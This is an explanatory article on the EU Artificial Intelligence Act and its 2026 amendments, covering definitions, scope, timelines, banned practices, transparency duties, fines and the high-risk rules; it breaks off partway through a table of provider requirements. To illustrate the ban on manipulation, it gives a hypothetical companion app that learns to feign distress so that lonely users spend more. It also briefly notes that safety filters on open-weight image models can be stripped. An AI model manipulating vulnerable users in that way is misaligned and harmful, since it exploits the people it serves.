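# The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)

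## How the Act became law and what it covers

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states directly, without a separate national statute. Its method comes from product-safety law. EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices have long required manufacturers to check a product against a list of legal requirements before selling it, put a CE mark on it, and answer to national inspectors who can withdraw it from sale. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) extends that scheme to AI and protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as well as health and safety.

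The Act is unusual because it extends product checks to harms that may not involve a defect, and much of the difficulty in applying it comes from this. A recruitment program that ranks women lower, for example, may be working exactly as its maker built it, whereas a lift that drops is plainly defective.

The strictness of the Act's rules depends mostly on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans the worst practices outright, such as reading employees' emotions at work (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons). High-risk systems, for example in border control, may be sold only after meeting a set of requirements. A third group, including chatbots and deepfakes, is subject to disclosure rules. Everything else is "minimal to no risk" and is unregulated, apart from a mild duty on companies to support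 AI literacy among their staff. The Commission estimated that this last group makes up 85% of all systems, but it made the estimate while drafting the proposal, before the chatbot boom. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside these four levels and have their own chapter.

### From ethics guidelines to regulation

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven principles ranging from human oversight to accountability. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 suggested mandatory requirements only for high-risk uses. Parliament asked for legislation that October, and the Commission published its proposal, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's choice of binding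 rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations common around the world.

The Council and Parliament then sought different changes to the 2021 proposal. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. It narrowed the definition of AI, added national security to the military exclusion, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and excluded systems whose output is merely accessory to a decision from the high-risk class. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Its rapporteurs were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Members wanted more bans, including a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, and wanted deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. They also added duties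 for "foundation models", which the proposal had not mentioned.

Foundation models and police use of biometrics were the last big disputes in the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Negotiators settled both by compromise on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. europeansources.info, a catalogue of EU documents, dates the signing to 13 June and publication in the Official Journal to 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

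The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of the Act's provisions and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

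### What counts as an AI system

The Act does not cover ordinary software, so its scope depends heavily on how Article 3(1) defines an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence physical or virtual environments. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits this definition into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July.

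Six of the seven exclude very little.

- **Machine-based.** The system runs on hardware and software. Quantum computers count, and so would biological systems that provide computing capacity.
- **Autonomy.** Only tools that a person operates by hand from start to finish fall out. Software that waits for someone to type something in, and then produces an answer by itself, has enough independence.
- **Adaptiveness.** The word "may" makes this optional. A model that stops learning on the day of its release still counts.
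- **Objectives.** A developer can write them in, as a cost function to minimise, or they can be implicit in the training data. They differ from the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.
- **Outputs.** The four kinds shade into one another. A ranking of job candidates is a recommendation while a human weighs it, and becomes a decision once the software applies it automatically.
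- **Influence on an environment.** A robot arm's surroundings qualify, and so do data flows and other software.

The remaining criterion, inference, nearly always decides whether a system counts as AI. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the way developers build a system, and it recognises two families of technique. One is machine learning, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled. The other is the logic- and knowledge-based approach, used in early medical expert systems that drew conclusions about a patient from rules supplied by doctors. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This distinction is awkward because people wrote the expert system's rules too. The best explanation is that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions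 nobody wrote down, while ordinary software carries out steps that somebody wrote.

It is unclear whether a classical chess program counts as an AI system under the Act. Such a program uses minimax, which means it looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers devised, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always replies well. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the program from the definition because it needs no prior learning from data. But a few pages earlier, the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. The European Union made this less clear in 2026 by adding a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. One code covers AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so learning from data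 cannot be a necessary condition. The classification makes no practical difference for a chess program, since the Act imposes no duties on its makers or users either way. It would matter a lot for a hand-written search program that assigns pupils to schools, because that is a listed high-risk use.

The Commission also excludes simple statistical prediction, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average or a customer's waiting time as the average of past waits. Few would object to excluding these programs, but the Commission's reasoning covers every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even one that technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt a neural network from regulation if it predicted no better than an average. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines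 fail to provide clarity* (2025), called this kind of reasoning strange. It is hard to disagree, because the Act's test concerns how a system arrives at its outputs, not how well it performs.

The case with money riding on it is credit scoring. Many lenders use logistic regression, which turns facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

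The x's are the facts and the b's are weights. A fitting procedure, rather than the bank, picks the weights that make the records of past borrowers most probable. A clerk could then do the arithmetic. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk example, so many lenders face the high-risk rules only if regression counts as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary, notes that insurers use the same methods to underwrite life and health policies.

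Banks lobbied to have techniques such as logistic regression excluded from the Act's definition of an AI system. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told national representatives it considered these techniques AI. By February 2025, the Commission's departments were arguing about the question, which delayed the guidelines on the definition, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The guidelines came out a day later, and the banks appeared to have won. In *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025), Bertuzzi read them as excluding logistic regression. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, takes some of the credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower reading.

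But the guidelines exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation, or for speeding up "traditional, well established optimisation methods", with linear and logistic regression as the examples. The illustrations that follow are about weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, so ICCL reads the exclusion as limited to that setting. ICCL also points out that, a few paragraphs later, the Commission distinguishes tuning a system's computing performance from adjusting its decision-making model. Regression that decides who gets a loan or a benefit does the second, so it is not excluded.

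ICCL has the better case on the text, because fitting weights to data on past borrowers is learning from data in the plainest sense of recital 12. The definition does not mention determinism or interpretability, and it makes adaptiveness optional, so Leaseurope cannot exclude regression by arguing that it is deterministic, interpretable and does not evolve after deployment. Nothing in the Act supports the Commission's other hint, that long use of a method suggests mere "basic data processing", which would make a technique's age a legal test. The industry has a stronger case on policy, since a model anyone can inspect needs less regulation for opacity. But simplicity does not help an applicant whom the model turns down because of skewed past records. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation, so a bank that relies on the guidelines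 risks its national regulator or the Court disagreeing.

### Models and systems

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. The closest it comes is recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to companies. The recital describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further parts, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. By this description, the trained weights of a large language model are a model, and a chatbot built on them is a system. If the chatbot can serve many purposes, it is also a *general-purpose AI system*. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product becomes a *downstream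 provider*.

The distinction between AI models and AI systems is disputed because the duties differ. The maker of a general-purpose model has obligations however the model is used, while the obligations for a system depend on its use. The Act has no separate set of rules for narrow models, such as a credit-scoring model that one firm sells to another as a file. The supplier of a narrow model must only agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and help it needs. The distinction also affects who supervises. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models and most systems that their makers build on them, while national authorities oversee most other systems.

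The line between a model and a system is unclear. Many developers sell access to a model through a programming interface, without a user interface but with standing instructions, content filters and perhaps the ability to search the web or run code. The recital alone does not make clear whether these additions are the "further components" that turn a model into a system. The Commission declared the question outside the scope of its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, but later referred readers to those same guidelines when answering a frequently asked question about how a model differs from a system.

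### Who must comply, and where

The Act places most duties on the *provider*, meaning a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for it. A firm that commissions AI software from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider. The *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that buys AI diagnostic software and uses it is a deployer. If it builds the software for its own wards, it is both provider and deployer.

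*Placing on the market* means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and *making available* means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. *Putting into service* applies only to systems and means supplying one directly to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. Before these events, a developer mostly has no duties under the Act.

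Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based; to deployers in the EU; and to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". Importers and distributors also have duties.

The last of those categories is the broadest. If a Dutch company hires an agency in India to screen job applicants, and the agency runs their files through its own AI system and sends back a ranking, the Act applies even though nobody has sold or operated the system in the EU. Otherwise, any company could avoid the Act by outsourcing. Recital 22 describes much the same arrangement but refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that someone use the output there. Because an article takes precedence over a recital, the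 Act may cover a foreign provider whose customer passes results on to Europe without telling it. It is unclear how a regulator would enforce this against a firm with no European presence.

### What the Act leaves out

The broadest exclusion covers AI systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Recital 24 covers systems with mixed uses. A company that markets image-recognition software to both the army and the police must comply with the Act. If the police borrow a purely military system, even temporarily, it comes under the Act and the police must make sure it complies. An army that uses a civilian product for defence remains outside the Act.

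The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Neither exemption covers an ordinary AI product just because a scientist uses it, so a general chatbot used in a chemistry laboratory is still regulated.

The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the company that supplied the tool must still meet all of its own duties.

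The Act's open-source exemption has almost no practical effect. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the disclosure rules. Those three groups carry the substantial duties, so the exemption only frees minimal-risk systems from the literacy duty. It applies only to AI systems, so open-source general-purpose models rely on a separate, narrower exemption.

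Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery. Sector laws are to incorporate the high-risk requirements instead. Other EU law still applies alongside the Act. Data protection rules have only narrow exceptions, such as for the use of sensitive data to detect bias, and member states may still give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI.

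### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments changed the Act's application dates, and many older guides still give the old ones. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the main timetable with the amendments included.

Systems already on sale get lenient treatment. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union made clear in the amending regulation's recitals that the first unit decides, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling that same design afterwards with no new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. (The European Commission gives 31 December 2030 for these in its answers to companies, but the amended Article 111(2)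 has the August date, and the article is the law.)

| Date | What starts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and scope, AI literacy, the original eight bans | Passed |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on governance, certification bodies and most penalties | Passed |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date: disclosure duties, start of enforcement, fines for providers of general-purpose models | Passed |
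| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Passed |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025; deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox (supervised testing scheme) running | Ahead |
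| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Ahead |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Ahead |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Ahead |

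## Banned uses, disclosure duties and fines

Article 5 of the Act bans nine AI practices, by the European Commission's count. Eight were in the 2024 text, and the 2026 amendments added the ninth. Conditions narrow each ban, and most disputes over real systems will be about those conditions. For the first eight, the table follows the wording that the Council of the EU published in 2024.

| Banned practice | What narrows the ban |
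|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | They must materially distort behaviour by impairing informed choice, and cause (or be reasonably likely to cause) significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Same tests of distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| Social scoring from behaviour or personality over time | The score must lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
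| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases from internet or CCTV images | Only untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education; medical and safety uses are exempt |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets is exempt |
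| Live biometric identification in public places | Only for law enforcement, with three permitted purposes |
| Generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Depends on the provider's intentions and safeguards, and on the deployer's purpose |

The first two bans cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so a company can break them unintentionally. For example, a companion app might learn by trial and error that lonely users spend more when it pretends to be upset. If those users run up serious debts, the company can't defend itself by saying that nobody designed the behaviour.

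The Act bans social scoring by companies as well as public bodies, but only where it leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. An insurer that charges a driver more after several speeding offences is using the record in a related context, and the increase is probably proportionate. A council that moved the driver's children down a school waiting list because of the same offences would be using the record in an unrelated context, which the Act prohibits.

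Four of the bans (crime prediction, face scraping, emotion inference and biometric sorting) apply to a seller only if it supplies the system "for this specific purpose". A firm may therefore sell an emotion-reading tool for market research. If an employer then uses the tool on its staff, only the employer breaks the law.

### Emotion recognition and crime prediction

A call centre breaks Article 5 if it uses software to estimate its own agents' anger from their voices, unless it does so for medical or safety reasons. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment and probation periods.

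If the company uses the same software only on customers, the ban does not apply, because the customers are not at work. The company must tell them that the system is running, and from December 2027 it will have to follow the high-risk rules. In practice the two uses are hard to separate because both voices are on the same line, so the company needs to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis. The company could also rank agents by how angry their customers became, which would put pressure on staff without inferring any employee's emotions.

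It is unclear whether the ban on emotion recognition at work covers software that judges employees' moods from the wording of their emails. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or voice, but Article 5 does not use that term. It bans AI systems that "infer emotions" at work. The Commission interprets this ban as also limited to biometric data, which would exclude software that analyses only the wording of emails. A court could instead read Article 5 literally and apply the ban to this software.

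Whether the Act bans a crime prediction depends on what the prediction is based on. A police force may not score residents on their age, neighbourhood and personality to predict who will commit burglary, but it may use AI to help detectives assess a suspect whom a witness and phone records already place at a burglary. This is allowed because the detectives' assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also exclude some predictions from the ban, including those about locations, companies and administrative offences.

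A score that estimates whether a released prisoner will reoffend falls between these cases. Past convictions are verifiable facts, but they concern old crimes rather than involvement in a new one, so the exemption for supporting a human assessment does not apply. The score may still be legal, because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where the term covers automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Convictions are personal data too, so a score that adds them to a profile is arguably still based solely on profiling. If courts disagree, a police force could escape the ban by adding one verifiable fact to an otherwise speculative score.

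### Live facial recognition by the police

*Remote biometric identification* means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with a face does not count, because the phone only compares that face with its owner's. The ban applies only if a system performs remote biometric identification in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes these four conditions from the Commission's guidelines.

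Parliament gave up its demand for a full ban on real-time remote biometric identification in the December 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Governments in the Council had wanted police to keep the technology for serious cases. A November 2023 negotiating draft, described in Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, let police use it to look for suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. In urgent cases, they could start without approval and seek it within 48 hours. The final text extended police use to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years but shortened the deadline for seeking approval to 24 hours.

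The Act permits live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

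Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, must authorise each use and keep it within strict limits of time, place and people. Police must also notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and the data protection authority. Nobody may rely solely on a match to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

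In a justified emergency, police may start using real-time remote biometric identification without authorisation or registration, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Recital 35 exempts input that police lawfully acquired under other legislation, so a watchlist photograph can stay on file.

Police may use the technology only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law must specify which of the Act's purposes and offences it covers, and it may be stricter than the Act.

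Civil-society groups had warned against this outcome before the deal. CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, told members of Parliament in February 2023 that without resistance, police facial recognition would "effectively become the rule and not the exception", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. After the Act passed, Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argued that it still allows broad use of such systems. Systems being tested in a regulatory sandbox need neither the rights assessment nor registration, and Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, feared that police could use one in an emergency, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*.

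Governments can reply that a total ban would stop police from searching a station's cameras for an abducted child, and that a judge has to approve such a search. This reply works well against the claim that the exceptions leave no ban at all, because routine scanning for shoplifters or people with unpaid fines remains illegal. It is weaker on privacy, because the system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one, so restricting whom police may look for does little to reduce the number of people scanned.

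The critics' best argument is about the ban's limit to "real time" identification, more than its exceptions. Article 5 does not cover police who film a demonstration and run the faces through a database the next morning, and only the high-risk rules will apply to them. A protester who fears being identified has little reason to care whether it happens on the spot or overnight. To prevent evasion, the Act treats identification after "limited short delays" as real time, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours.

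### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced it in response to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

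Providers can break the ban in two ways. The first is to supply a system intended to make such material. An app advertised as a way to undress strangers is illegal even if its other filters work well. An app for making sexual images of consenting adults can be legal, but the European Union expects its provider to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

The second concerns systems built for something else, such as a general image generator. Supplying one is illegal if two things are true together:

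- the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A one-off image would not be enough, because the output must be reproducible. The recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Under the recitals, whether safeguards are "adequate" depends on the state of the art, so a filter that satisfies the law today may not in a few years.

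The rules are hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their makers cannot repair copies already on other people's computers, and the recitals allow for this by making the duty to correct misuse depend on how the provider released the system. However, the regulation does not specify which changes count as a "significant technical modification". If deleting one line of code to disable the safety filter does not count, a detachable filter would be a weak safeguard, and the maker would have to build protection into the model itself.

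A deployer breaks the ban only if it sets out to make a forbidden image, including by getting round the safeguards of a lawful system. A design studio that uses a badly protected image generator for landscapes does not break the ban if the generator produces a forbidden image by accident.

The definition excludes cartoonish figures, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and minor edits that make an existing image no more explicit, such as brightening it. For child abuse material, national law may excuse police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to check its defences.

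The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home does not violate Article 5. Authorities have to use criminal law against the teenager, but the Act does apply to the company that supplied the app.

### What people must be told

The disclosure duties in Article 50 started on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the amended text. Two duties fall on providers and the rest on deployers. People must receive the information no later than their first interaction or exposure. Most of the duties have exemptions for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

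**Chatbots.** The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange and calls for a narrow reading of "obvious". A voice agent that phones customers and sounds human would have to identify itself as AI.

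**Marking.** Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, such as a record in the file's metadata or a watermark hidden in the pixels. The mark must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualifier weakens the duty in practice, because a screenshot can strip out metadata and a short text has little room for a hidden pattern. The European Commission exempts source code, short strings of characters and output that only machines will process. The article itself exempts standard editing, such as routine photo correction.

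**Deepfakes.** A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a label people can see or hear. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. For obviously artistic or satirical works, the label need only disclose the AI content in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of a flood in an invented town could count. This reading makes sense as a defence against fake news, but the word "existing" does not easily support it.

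Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not need a label if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. A newspaper that takes editorial responsibility for AI-drafted articles can therefore publish them unlabelled if its editors check the substance and not just the spelling.

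A private person who posts a deepfake on social media for fun does not have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts does.

Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell people that the system is operating, whether it analyses them live or from a recording. Article 50 does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, so a call centre could tell its customers only that software is analysing their mood. Data protection law may entitle those customers to more information.

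The extension to 2 December for generative systems already on the market applied only to marking, so older chatbots still had to identify themselves from August. Content made before then does not need to be labelled.

A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet the marking and labelling duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have assessed it as adequate. Signatories can cite the code to show regulators how they comply, while companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may get more questions. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm guide, notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the Commission later found the code inadequate, it could impose common rules instead.

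### Fines and who imposes them

As amended, Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII Penalties*). The limit is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies just above SME size, except for banned practices. The turnovers below are illustrative.

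| Breach | Ceiling | Large firm, turnover €50 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | Small firm, turnover €4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €3.5 billion | €35 million | €280,000 |
| Disclosure and most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion | €3 million | €120,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million | €1 million | €40,000 |

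Because of the exception for banned practices, the mid-cap in the table risks a fine of more than a third of its annual turnover, whereas an SME with a turnover of €40 million risks at most 7%, or €2.8 million. These are maximums, and authorities must consider factors such as the gravity of the breach, the number of people it affected, whether it was intentional, and any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

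National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement of the Article 5 bans as highly scattered, because several authorities in one country may each enforce different parts of the article.

The 2026 amendments moved supervision of some of the most widely used AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Under Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both. It therefore supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority supervises a start-up's chatbot built on another company's model. Exceptions to this rule include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities or banks provide. The AI Office also supervises AI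 that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The AI Office's authority extends to deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. If an advertising agency uses a big developer's image generator to make an unlabelled deepfake, the AI Office supervises the developer's compliance for the generator, and a national authority supervises the agency's. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months.

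Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers much like those of a competition authority. It can demand documents, enter and seal business premises, and order a company to give access to its system and explain it. It can accept binding commitments instead of finding a breach, and must publish those decisions along with any fines. It can add daily penalties to force compliance, of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for the large firm in the table comes to almost €7 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties. Fines on providers of general-purpose models follow separate rules.

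Fines for violating the original eight bans became possible on 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

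## High-risk AI systems

An AI system can be classed as *high-risk* under product-safety law or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. It is legal in the EU, but from 2 December 2027 its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and employers who use it will also have duties.

### Products and their safety components

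The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions for classifying an AI system as high-risk under the product route. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

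The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, for example by stopping lift doors from closing on a passenger. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't count, such as a system that groups lift passengers by floor to shorten the wait.

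The narrower definition excludes fewer components than it appears to, because it keeps the other half of the old definition. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Passenger-grouping software in a lift is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

In 2026, the European Union removed machinery, including industrial robots, from this route and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's rules start to apply to other products. If the Commission misses that date, AI in machinery will have no equivalent requirements to meet.

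### The list of uses

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas, and a system can be high-risk under the annex only if it has one of those uses. The Commission can change the list only by a formal legal act.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
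| Education | Admissions, marking, spotting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating work according to behaviour |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance pricing, emergency dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessment of travellers, examining asylum and visa applications |
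| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing votes |

The Act lists targeted job advertising, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses of AI in employment. A tool that ranks applicants does the last two. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not exempt the tool, because the European Commission considers only its intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Employment* page applies the high-risk employment category broadly, including a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers, because a low ranking can deprive someone of their livelihood. It excludes software that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy, even if it improves their chances, because the applicant controls the software and the employer is not involved.

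The high-risk list covers credit scoring of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, yet its draft guidelines exclude a system that scores an unincorporated business from business data alone. They also exclude an assessment of an owner's own creditworthiness when the owner backs a company loan. The Commission's reason is that the company is the main beneficiary, although the owner could lose a house if the company defaults.

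### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the class even though its use is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk and does only one or more of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews
- improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as bias in earlier hiring, without replacing or influencing the human assessment
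- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The ranking tool is therefore always high-risk, because it profiles every candidate by using their personal data to assess how well they would do the job.

A tool that only reformats CVs, putting each applicant's education and work history under the same headings, does not evaluate applicants. The European Commission accepts that such a tool is exempt. In its example, it describes the task as "narrow procedural" but cites the clause on preparatory work. The tool is exempt under either clause.

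The Commission's draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. If a vendor feeds a CV formatter's output into a ranking tool, the formatter is therefore part of a high-risk system unless it is separable and does not shape the ranking. Similarly, a searchable CV database becomes a ranking tool if it sorts candidates by predicted fit rather than just listing, for example, everyone with a nursing licence.

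A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter for the view that industry lobbying produced these carve-outs.

### What the provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. Applied to the ranking tool, they come to roughly this:

| Article | Requirement | For the ranking tool |
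|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Test whether it marks down career breaks, which would hurt many mothers |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions it learned from favoured men |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Describe the design, the training data and the test results |
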